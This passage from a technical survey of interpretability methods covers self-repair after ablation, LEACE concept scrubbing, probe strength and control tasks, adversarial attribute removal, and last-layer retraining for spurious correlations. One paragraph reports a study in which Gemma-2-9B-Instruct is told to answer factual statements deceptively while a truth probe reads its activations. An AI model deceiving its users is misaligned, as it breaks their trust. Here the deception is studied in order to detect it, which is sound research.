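McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how later layers rebuild erased information in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a named player plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt. They expected the score of the model's highest-scoring answer to fall by at least as much as the layer had directly contributed to it, but it often fell by less.

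Two changes in later layers restored part of the lost score. In the examples, another attention layer contributed more to the answer's score, and late MLP layers, which process each position separately and often lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, caused this behaviour, but this model was trained without dropout.

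Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. (They are unrelated to the head of a classifier.) They tested several families of models on ordinary text instead of factual prompts, and defined

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

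If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Disabling a helpful head sometimes even raised the score.

Some of this compensation had little to do with the missing head's function. Before computing the final scores, these models divide the running sum by a measure of its size. Disabling a head tends to shrink the sum, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the sum counts for more. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. They also found a few neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier head contributes. If a head adds 1 to a score and these neurons subtract 0.7, disabling the head removes both effects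 and lowers the score by only 0.3.

Later layers do not have to reconstruct anything the head had represented in either case, so self-repair can occur without re-derivation. The astronomy experiment shows that re-derivation can also occur without complete self-repair, since spatial extent became readable again while some of the damage to redshift remained. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers also replace the missing features or only make up for their effect on the score.

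Self-repair is one of several reasons a small change in a classifier's output after pruning can mislead. If removing a watermark unit barely changes the "carton" score, the unit may have been unimportant, other units may already have carried the same signal, or later layers may have compensated. In AION-1, the attention head in block 1 that best encoded spatial extent reached a probe R² of 0.767, yet disabling it changed the redshift R² by less than 0.002, even among the largest galaxies. The other 11 heads together reached a probe R² of 0.771, so the copies they already held are enough to explain the result.

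### Erasing at every layer

If later layers rebuild the information, one can erase it again at each layer. *LEACE* introduced this method, called concept scrubbing. The earlier method INLP deletes so many directions that using it at several layers of a language model makes its output gibberish, but LEACE changes each layer much less.

Erasers that are all fitted to the unedited model can fail when switched on together, because the first eraser changes the activations that every later layer receives. Suppose that in the unedited model, watermarked and clean images differ on average by (4, 1) at layer 2, where the 4 comes from layer 1 and layer 2 adds the 1. After an eraser at layer 1 removes the 4, the difference at layer 2 is (0, 1). A projection that deletes the old direction, (4, 1), leaves 97% of this new difference.

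Scrubbing therefore goes through the network in order:

1. Run the data up to the first layer, and fit LEACE to the activations there.
2. Apply the eraser to those activations.
3. Run the next layer on the erased activations, and fit a new eraser to the result.
4. Repeat until the last layer.

This takes either a lot of storage or repeated computation. In the original experiments, storing every activation for the next step took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the activations each time avoids that storage, but the total computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

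The position of the erasers also matters. *LEACE* placed them at the input to each transformer block, immediately after a normalisation step. In the usual transformer design, the block receives the normalised copy while the original sum continues along the residual connection. The erasers therefore remove the concept from each block's input but not from the sum, and an output layer without its own eraser could still read it there. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), a study of speech recognition models, describes scrubbing as erasure at each layer's output, before the next layer receives it, which also covers whatever the residual connection carries.

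#### Part of speech in language models

*LEACE* scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models, using about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test the models. The table gives the results for four of the models in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The random control deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions at each layer, and SAL is an earlier erasure method that does not adjust for correlations between units. The last column shows a baseline that predicts tokens only from how often each one occurs.

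| Model | No edit | Random control | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Deleting the same number of random directions did almost no harm, which supports that conclusion. SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model, so using SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the models use part of speech.

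*LEACE* may also overstate how much erasing a concept harms a model. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech should not by itself do that much harm, so some of the damage probably comes from later layers receiving activations unlike those in training. Part of speech is also related to much of the other information a language model needs about a word, and LEACE removes whatever is linearly correlated with it. A watermark that has little to do with the rest of the image should be easier to remove without other damage. *LEACE* called for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

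#### What linear scrubbing leaves open

Even perfect scrubbing guarantees only that linear probes fail wherever an eraser is applied. Between two erasers, a block can still decode nonlinear information about the watermark and use it. Suppose a block uses it to raise the "carton" score by 1 on dark watermarked photographs and lower it by 1 on bright ones. If half the photographs are dark, the average effect is zero, so the next eraser has nothing to remove, even though adding a watermark would still change the score of every photograph.

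Part of speech is labeled for each word, but a watermark usually has one label for the whole image, so someone scrubbing an image transformer has to decide which activations to average. As with spatial extent in AION-1, fitting each eraser to the average over all patches would leave differences between patches that the next attention step could use. Fitting a separate eraser at each position would prevent this if attention weights were fixed, but they depend on the image, which makes the attention step nonlinear.

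Linear probes cannot reveal either kind of nonlinear leak in a scrubbed model. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed syntactic information from transformers trained for translation and for converting sentences into formal representations of their meaning. It then used linear classifiers on the final encoder layer to check that the information was gone, and concluded that nonlinearly encoded features should have a negligible influence, although these classifiers could not have detected them. The paper also infers from the models' performance after scrubbing that most of the syntactic information they used was linearly encoded, which is a better argument. However, it applies only to what those models used for those tasks, and an image classifier may use a watermark differently.

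## How strong a probe should test for leftover information

To check an edit, a researcher can train a new probe on the edited activations and see whether it detects the artifact. The result depends on what the probe can compute. For instance, no linear probe can read the two-unit watermark code, but a probe with two ReLU units reads it perfectly.

A linear probe is too weak a test if nonlinear layers follow the edit, because those layers may recover and use a watermark that the probe cannot detect.

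A more powerful probe has the opposite problem. It can predict the artifact label even if the classifier ignores the artifact, because its training rewards any way of predicting the label from the activation. The probe may rely on legitimate content. In the New Zealand X-rays, for example, it can detect a collapsed lung and predict a chest tube from that. It can also use calculations that the classifier's own layers never perform.

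### The limit of an unlimited probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) analyzed probing with no limit on the probe. They studied grammar in BERT using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, no calculation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with anything else.

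If no two sentences produce the same activations in BERT, each sentence can be recovered from its activations. Computing the activations cannot add information about grammar, and neither can recovering the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, regardless of what BERT has learned.

The same argument applies to edits. An unlimited probe can undo EGEM's scaling unless a factor is exactly zero. A projection removes one direction, but two different photographs will almost never have the same values in the remaining 511 directions of a 512-unit layer, so an unlimited probe could still identify the photograph and whether it had a watermark. The probe would miss the watermark only if the edit gave a watermarked photograph and its clean copy the same activation. Nearly every edit would fail this test, so it cannot be used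 to distinguish good edits from bad ones.

### Control tasks

One way to decide how far to limit a probe is to measure how much it can learn without help from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

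| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore advise caution in attributing its high accuracy to ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

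Selecting probes this way could be risky when testing an edit. A small probe with ten hidden units responds to only ten directions of the activation, but the ten weakly correlated pairs of units in the earlier covariance example spread the watermark over twenty, so the probe would miss part of the signal.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is trivial, since the ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation. Selectivity was also misleading in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a method that gets the answer by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective of those compared, although other evidence had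 indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a random task cannot draw on anything in the model.

Photographs also have no equivalent of a vocabulary, because each one usually appears only once. A control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) transfers more easily. The paper's probes predict whether patching a language model's hidden state into another run will succeed. Success is more likely for states from early in a chain of reasoning, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position to rule out probes that only detect position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the shuffled ones in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

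For an artifact, the equivalent is to shuffle the artifact labels among images of the same class. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can beat chance only by recognising the class. If a probe for the tube in the New Zealand X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.95, that would be only 0.064 higher than the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. Their reason is an inequality:

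information about the artifact ≥ H − L

Here H is the uncertainty about the artifact before seeing the activation, and L is the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new data. Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, extracting the information and "learning the task" are the same thing, because a probe could not learn to predict the artifact from activations that contained no information about it.

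A probe that does well on new images shows that the activations contain information about the artifact. The information may still be there when a probe does badly, because the probe gives only a lower bound, which may be far too low. This matters more when testing edits than when studying grammar, since someone testing an edit usually hopes to show that the information is absent.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how loose the bound can be. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, because its activations determine the word. Yet BERT's estimate for parts of speech was lower than fastText's in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. They attribute this to limited training data.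 They conclude that researchers should measure how easy the information is to extract, but leave developing that measure to others.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easy information is to extract by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no bits and an even guess between two labels takes one bit. The receiver also needs the probe, and there are two ways to count the bits for that.

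A variational code adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the message. An online code sends the labels in batches. The sender and receiver train a probe on the batches sent so far and use it to encode the next one, so a pattern that takes many examples to learn makes the message longer.

Suppose there are 1,000 images, half of them with a watermark. Encoding the labels without a probe takes 1 bit per image, or 1,000 bits. If a probe learns to detect the watermark after 50 images and the remaining labels then take 0.2 bits each, the total is 50 + 950 × 0.2 = 240 bits. If an edit makes the probe need 500 images instead, the total is 500 + 500 × 0.2 = 600 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, so the edit's effect shows up only in the code length.

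Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a nonlinear probe on ELMo's first layer. The probe's accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The online code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. Code lengths stayed stable across ten probe sizes, but accuracies varied.

This works well for comparing two edits, but it gives no threshold for how long the code should be. The code will also be short if the probe can easily predict the artifact from the class. Code length also measures how hard it is for a new probe to learn the watermark from scratch, while the classifier's later layers may already have learned to read it.

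### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to a particular class of readers, written V. The usable information in an activation is the reduction in loss that the best reader in V can achieve by looking at it:

I_V = (lowest loss in V without the activation) − (lowest loss in V with it)

If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a suitable loss, it amounts to R².

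Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates usable information for that reader. The two-unit watermark is a smaller example. It contains 0 bits of usable information for linear readers, because their lowest loss is 1 bit per image with or without the activation. After the ReLU layer, a linear reader can get the loss arbitrarily close to 0, so the usable information is 1 bit.

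Under this definition, an edit that achieves linear guardedness leaves the activation with no information about the artifact that linear readers can use. If a nonlinear layer then re-derives the artifact, linear readers can use the remaining information again. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a strongly nonlinear encoding can hold much total information but little usable information. It also defines usable information conditional on another variable, which can express how much an activation reveals about the artifact beyond what the class already reveals.

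Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimation error. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of images and grows with the complexity of V, so a larger class of readers needs more data. But the theory does not determine which class to choose.

### Matching the probe to the later layers

An obvious choice for V is the set of functions that the layers after the edit could compute. If the best probe in that set fails, those layers should not be able to use the artifact either. The probe is linear if the edit comes right before a linear last layer, and nonlinear if the edit comes earlier.

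The rule fails even for a linear last layer. Suppose the last layer computes the "carton" score as *u* + *v* from the two-unit code, and the classifier answers "carton" when the score is above 1. Clean images always score 0, while half of the watermarked images score 2 and the other half −2. Both groups average 0, so the best linear probe does no better than a constant guess. Yet the classifier labels half of the watermarked images "carton" and none of the clean ones.

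The mismatch arises because the classifier's final decision is nonlinear, even though its scores are linear. Measuring the linear probe's accuracy as well as its loss would catch this case, since a threshold at 1 labels 75% of the images correctly. In general, the probe needs to be somewhat stronger than the layers it stands in for.

Fel and colleagues use a stronger probe at the last layer of DINOv2. They argue that their nonlinear probe has more capacity than the network that reads this layer, so its failure implies that no information about the background is available. This is a reasonable claim about what that network could use, provided that training found something close to the best probe. But the information may still be present, and a larger probe or more images might reveal it.

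At earlier layers, it is harder to make a probe as strong as the layers that follow. The remaining transformer blocks form a larger network than most probes, have trained on far more data, and receive activations from every position in the image. In the astronomy model, for example, even a nonlinear probe on the average activation would have lacked the differences between patches, which later layers could use.

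The probe that most closely matches the later layers would be a copy of them, retrained to predict the artifact instead of the class. It would have the same architecture and inputs as the originals. But retraining can teach the copy calculations that the original layers do not perform, so its success would show only what those layers could learn to do.

### Why the probe must be fresh

The probe has to be new, whatever its strength, because an edit or training procedure tends to defeat the particular probe it uses. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed this with tweet classifiers. One classifier predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the attribute to remove was the author's race, which the dataset inferred from location and wording.

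They used adversarial training, in which a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the attribute from the classifier's activations. Training updates the adversary to predict better and reverses the same signal for the layers that produce the activations, so those layers learn to make the adversary fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about the same as guessing.

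Elazar and Goldberg then froze the classifier and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict race. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, but reached 56.0% accuracy. They found a similar gap in three other settings, where the adversary's accuracy was also near 50%.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
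| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentioned another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentioned another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentioned another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, the attacker kept most of its advantage over guessing, even though nothing seemed to be left, judging by the adversary's score. The attacker had no extra capacity, so the difference must come from how the two networks trained. The classifier only had to defeat the current adversary at each step, while the attacker could train from scratch on fixed activations. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all reduced the leak, but none eliminated it.

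On a further 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy on race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. In *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, which Elazar also co-wrote, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues dispute how far such results generalise. They found that the attacker performed poorly on new samples of the same kind of text and on other kinds, which suggests that it relied on correlations peculiar to its own sample. A fresh probe should therefore also be tested on images from a different source, such as another hospital, before anyone concludes that it has found the artifact itself.

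### Artifacts that the class predicts

A fresh probe can still mislead if the artifact and the class are correlated in its data. Elazar and Goldberg also built datasets with such correlations, including one in which men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. A probe that detects only sentiment would predict gender with 80% accuracy on that data. They avoided this problem by training and testing their probe on balanced data, where sentiment does not predict gender.

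The probe's training data needs to be balanced too, not just its test data. A probe that has learned to guess the artifact from the class will do badly on balanced images, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the artifact information is gone. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use the task's features even when the artifact's own features are sufficient.

Another solution is to train a separate probe on the images from each class. These images all have the same label, so the probe has to rely on some other difference to separate images with the artifact from those without it. Pont and Garth did this for all four of their datasets, testing each example with the probe for its true class. The table gives balanced accuracy and repeats the nonlinear results for comparison.

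| Data | Guessing from the class alone | Linear within class, no edit | Linear within class, after LEACE | Nonlinear across classes, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0% | 92.9% | 86.2% | 87.3% |
| Surgeons and nurses | 88.2% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| Tweets | 50.0% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Online comments | 50.0% | 75.9% | 66.7% | 68.0% |

LEACE passed the usual test, a linear probe across all classes, on every dataset, but it failed both of these tests. The first column is calculated from the number of test examples in each group. It is 50% for the three datasets with balanced test sets. The biographies kept their original imbalance, so someone could guess the gender correctly 88.2% of the time from the profession alone.

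This makes the result for KRaM, an erasure method that also targets nonlinear information, hard to interpret without the within-class test. After KRaM, a nonlinear probe predicted the gender in the biographies with 88.3% accuracy. The profession alone would give almost exactly that accuracy, so this result can't show whether other information about gender remained. Linear probes within each profession still reached 79.4%, which shows that information about gender itself remained.

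Within-class linear probes can't replace a nonlinear one either. When Pont and Garth rearranged the features of the online comments before applying LEACE, the within-class probes' scores fell from 66.7% to 55.1%, close to chance, while the nonlinear probe's score stayed at about 69%.

Within-class tests are limited by how few examples there are of the rarest combinations of class and artifact. In Waterbirds, the probe for waterbirds has only 56 training images with a land background. If every image in a class has the artifact, the probe has no artifact-free images for comparison, and the researcher has to collect or create some. A strict standard may also be impossible to meet without losing class information. When artifact and class are correlated, an edit that defeats linear probes for the artifact both across two classes and within each one also makes the class linearly unreadable.

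### Testing several concepts at once

An artifact may be correlated with many things besides the class. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) argues against decoding concepts one at a time, because each probe's score then depends on every correlation in the audit data.

They demonstrated this with a VGG16 network trained on photographs of skin lesions that never included an artificial microscope circle, so it could not have learned to rely on the circle. They then tested it on nine datasets in which the correlation between the circle and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. To compare methods, they expressed the score for each of nine artifacts and nine diagnoses as a share of the total. The linear probe's share for the circle rose with the correlation, reaching 12%, although the network was the same each time.

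Their alternative, ICON, looks at all the concepts together and asks how much of a layer's variance each one explains. It works in two steps:

1. Partial least squares, a relative of linear regression, combines the concepts and the class into uncorrelated components that account for variation in the activations.
2. ICON divides each component's variance among the original concepts. If several concepts could explain the same variance, it goes to the one that contributes most.

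ICON lists whatever no concept explains as a separate share. In the same nine tests, it gave the circle a share of less than 1% in the last two layers. When Rane and colleagues instead trained ten networks with the circle on 0% to 90% of melanomas, the circle's share at the output rose from about zero to 43%. In simulated images with known causes, ICON was more accurate than seven other methods at the two internal layers tested, although one of those methods was slightly more accurate at the output.

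The critique is convincing if the question is whether a network relies on an artifact. The probe was in a sense right about the clean network, since the circle was in the test images and the early layers encoded it. The mistake was to treat the probe's score as a measure of importance.

ICON has a serious gap as a test of erasure, however, because it is a linear method. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that strongly nonlinear encoding can end up in the unexplained share. LEACE removes all covariance between the artifact and the activations, so ICON would probably report little or nothing after LEACE, even if a nonlinear probe could still detect the artifact. A small share of variance can also contain a lot of information. In the earlier example of 100 units with weak copies of an artifact, the artifact explains about 6% of the variance if half the images have it, but a linear probe detects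 it almost perfectly.

### A ladder of tests

No single probe settles the question, so Fel and colleagues propose a series of tests that depart further and further from the original probe, with each result supporting a different conclusion. The researcher first reuses the original probe, then trains a new linear one, then a new nonlinear one, and then probes another layer.

| Test | If the probe finds the artifact | If the probe is at chance |
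|---|---|---|
| Original probe, edited layer | The edit did not remove even the signal it targeted | That direction no longer works, which a projection guarantees anyway |
| Fresh linear probe, edited layer | The edit missed a direction, or the fit does not carry over to new images | Linear readers cannot use this activation to reduce their loss, but nonlinear ones may |
| Fresh nonlinear probe, edited layer | Information remains, possibly through the class or another correlated feature | This kind of probe could not find it with the available data |
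| Fresh linear probe, later layer | The model's own layers have made the artifact readable, or it bypassed the edit | It is not linearly readable at that layer, but it may still be present |

A fifth test uses a separate model to examine the input or output. This test gives no information about the edited model. With an image classifier, for example, a second model that spots the watermark in the photograph shows only that the watermark is visible.

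The tests do not form a strict order from easy to hard. A linear probe at a later layer is simpler than a nonlinear probe at the edited layer, but it can draw on the computation between the two layers. In DINOv2, for example, linear probes detected the background again soon after LEACE was applied. If the nonlinear probe succeeded but linear probes failed at every later layer, the information would still be present at the edited layer, but the model would never make it linearly readable.

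If a clean network is available, its probe scores at the same layer are a fairer target for the edited model than chance-level scores. Even a network that never learned to use a microscope circle encodes it in its early layers, because the circle is in the picture.

The class scores may be the most informative place for a later test. Any effect the artifact has on the model's predictions must appear in these few numbers, so even a powerful probe has little else to work with. Suppose the researcher tests the probe on new photographs, each with and without the watermark. If the probe can tell the two versions apart from the scores, the watermark must have changed the model's output, because nothing else differs between them. If it can't, the watermark may still raise some scores and lower others while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, which only a comparison within each pair would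 reveal.

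## Suppressing reliance and removing it

Probes test what an activation contains, but the point of a correction is to change what the classifier does. An edit can have three different results:

- **Erased information:** no probe of a stated class can read the artifact from a given activation.
- **Suppressed reliance:** something blocks the artifact's effect on the output, but the features that carried it remain, and a small change can reconnect them.
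- **Removed reliance:** the output does not depend on the artifact by any route, and small changes to the model do not restore the dependence.

Erasure can hold at one layer and fail at the next because it concerns a single activation, whereas reliance concerns the whole model. Just as researchers who claim erasure have to specify the class of probes, those who claim to have removed reliance have to specify which changes to the model count as small. Resetting one weight, fitting a new last layer and retraining every layer are different tests, and a model could pass one and fail another.

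### Four cases

Whether a linear probe can read a watermark and whether the watermark changes the output are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Watermark changes the output | Watermark does not change the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe can read it** | A watermark unit has a large weight in the "carton" score | The same unit has a weight of zero |
| **Linear probe cannot read it** | A ReLU layer decodes the two-unit code, and the result raises the "carton" score | The same ReLU layer decodes the code, but the result has a weight of zero |

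The top left cell is an ordinary shortcut. Setting the weight to zero moves the network to the top right, where reliance is suppressed. The unit still responds to watermarks, and restoring that one weight brings the shortcut back. A network that never learned the shortcut can also be in this cell, like the skin-lesion network that encoded microscope circles without having trained on any. A new last layer could still learn to use the circles.

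In the bottom left cell, linear probes cannot recover the information at the edited layer, yet the classifier relies on it fully. The network in the bottom right cell passes both tests, but changing one weight would restore the shortcut here too. Reliance would be removed in a stronger sense if the network gave a photograph and its watermarked copy the same activation, because then no change to the later layers could make the network distinguish them. A linear probe and an output test would give the same results for that network as for the one in the bottom right cell.

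Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) proved a general version of this point in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*. Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. They asked what happens if an unlearned model and one retrained without the data give identical outputs but have different activations.

Suppose both models have a linear last layer, and one training step on image xᵢ updates only that layer. The scores for another image x then change by

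−η (φ(x)·φ(xᵢ)) gᵢ

where η is the step size, φ(x) is the activation, and gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the scores. Models with the same outputs have the same gᵢ, so any difference in how they respond comes from the products φ(x)·φ(xᵢ). Unless those products match for every pair of images, a single step on some image will make the outputs diverge.

For example, suppose one network computes its "carton" score from a cardboard unit with weight 1 and a watermark unit with weight 0, and another uses only the cardboard unit, with weight 1. The two networks give every image the same score. A training step on a watermarked carton, which activates each unit at 1, then adds 0.1 times each unit's activation to its weight. The first network's weights become 1.1 and 0.1, so a watermark on a photograph of a cat now raises that network's "carton" score by 0.1 but still has no effect on the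 second network's score.

### Readable features that do not drive the output

Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a language model uses a property by deleting the information a probe identified and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance for the task. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decodability is Not Causality* that later work added two requirements, that the deletion be complete and that it leave unrelated information intact. INLP can remove unrelated information because it makes many excess deletions.

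Tiwari and colleagues looked for the same gap inside a single probe. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A linear probe read truth-related information from layer 20. They used a sparse autoencoder to split that layer's activations into 16,384 features, and ranked the features in two ways:

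- by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights;
- by how sensitive the difference between the model's "True" and "False" scores was to the feature.

Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features closest to the probe's direction were not among the 100 that affected the answer most.

They then ablated sets of features and counted how often the answer changed. Ablating 16 features from the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and ablating 54 such features changed 27%. Sets of the same size that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and random sets changed 1%. Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from garbled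 output.

As expected, the shared features had more effect on the answers, since sensitivity was one of the criteria for choosing them. It is more informative that the probe-only features moved the probe a lot and the answers only a little. This gap depends partly on the ranking, which ignored how active each feature was. When the team chose 16 features by their actual contributions to the probe's reading, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers. The gap was also narrower on statements not used for the rankings, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

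Deleting the features that a watermark probe weights most heavily is therefore as poor a test of whether an image classifier relies on watermarks as deleting a single artifact direction.

### Last-layer retraining

Some corrections deliberately leave the artifact readable. In last-layer retraining, a researcher freezes the feature extractor and fits a new linear last layer on a smaller set of images in which the artifact and the class are uncorrelated. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this method in *Last layer re-training is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations* (2022).

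In an invented version of Waterbirds, the label is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. A bird unit equals the label plus random noise with a variance of 1. A background unit is 1 on water and −1 on land, and matches the label in 95% of the training images. Least-squares regression on these images gives the bird unit a weight of 0.16 and the background unit a weight of 0.76. A typical waterbird on land scores 0.16 − 0.76 = −0.60, so the classifier labels it a landbird.

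On balanced images, the background does not predict the label, so regression now gives the bird unit a weight of 0.5 and the background unit a weight of 0. The same waterbird scores 0.5. The activations have not changed, so a probe can still read the background perfectly.

There is a good case that this is sufficient, because a classifier's users see its predictions, not its activations, and a feature with no effect on the predictions does them no harm. No layers follow the new last layer to re-derive the artifact. The researcher need not find an artifact direction, and features that overlap with the artifact stay intact. The method also works well if ordinary training has already produced good features for the real task. Wang and Lu report that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 89.8%, so much of the information needed to recognise the birds must already have been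 in the frozen activations.

Leaving the artifact in place can even help a classifier avoid relying on it. Suppose the bird unit also picks up some of the background, so that it equals the label plus half the background value plus noise. The best weights on balanced images are then 0.5 for the bird unit and −0.25 for the background unit. The negative weight cancels the background's influence through the bird unit, so the background's total effect on the score is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0. Pruning the background unit afterward would undo this correction, and the classifier would rely on the background again. The weight on an artifact's unit therefore doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on the artifact.

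The argument for sufficiency fails if the extractor never learned the intended features. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a small network that shows this, using two groups of training data. A shortcut predicts the label in both groups, while a more complex feature has opposite relationships to the label in the larger and smaller groups, so its contributions cancel. When trained on all the data, the network never learns the complex feature. When retrained without the smaller group, which can be an arbitrarily small share of the data, it learns that feature and barely relies on the shortcut. Putting a new last layer on the original network could not achieve this, because that network lacks the complex feature.

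The other limitation is that the artifact remains available to anyone who later retrains the last layer again. By the definitions above, last-layer retraining therefore suppresses reliance rather than removing it, however accurate the resulting model is.

### Measuring what remains of a cue's effect

Worst-group accuracy counts errors, so it can miss changes in the scores that do not change the predicted class. Wang and Lu therefore also measure the normalized cue residual (NCR), which compares the corrected prediction with the prediction on an image without the cue:

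NCR = JS(p_corrected, p_removed) / JS(p_original, p_removed)

Each *p* is a set of class probabilities. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets are identical and grows the more they differ. An NCR of 1 means the correction brought the prediction no closer to the cue-free one, and 0 means the corrected prediction matches it exactly.

Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 90% on the original image and 60% after someone replaces the background. If a correction lowers the probability on the original image to 70%, a third of the difference remains, but the NCR is only 0.09. For small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the difference, so an NCR of 0.61 means that about 78% of the original difference remains, and an NCR of 0.14 means that about 37% remains.

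Wang and Lu used this measure to compare established methods with their own, Evidence Reset. Their method keeps the classifier frozen and, for each image, picks a layer that comes before the cue locks in. It blanks the activations at the cue's positions, and a small added network fills them in from the surrounding activations. The table gives averages over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. GroupDRO trains the network to do better on whichever group has the highest loss, and JTT trains it a second time with extra weight on the images it first got wrong.

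| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, NCR | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, NCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| JTT | 88.2% | 0.68 | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Replacing the cue in the input | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
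| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

Last-layer retraining came within four percentage points of Evidence Reset's accuracy on Waterbirds, but its residual was more than four times as large. Taken at face value, these results mean that retraining corrected most of the errors but left much of the background's effect on the probabilities.

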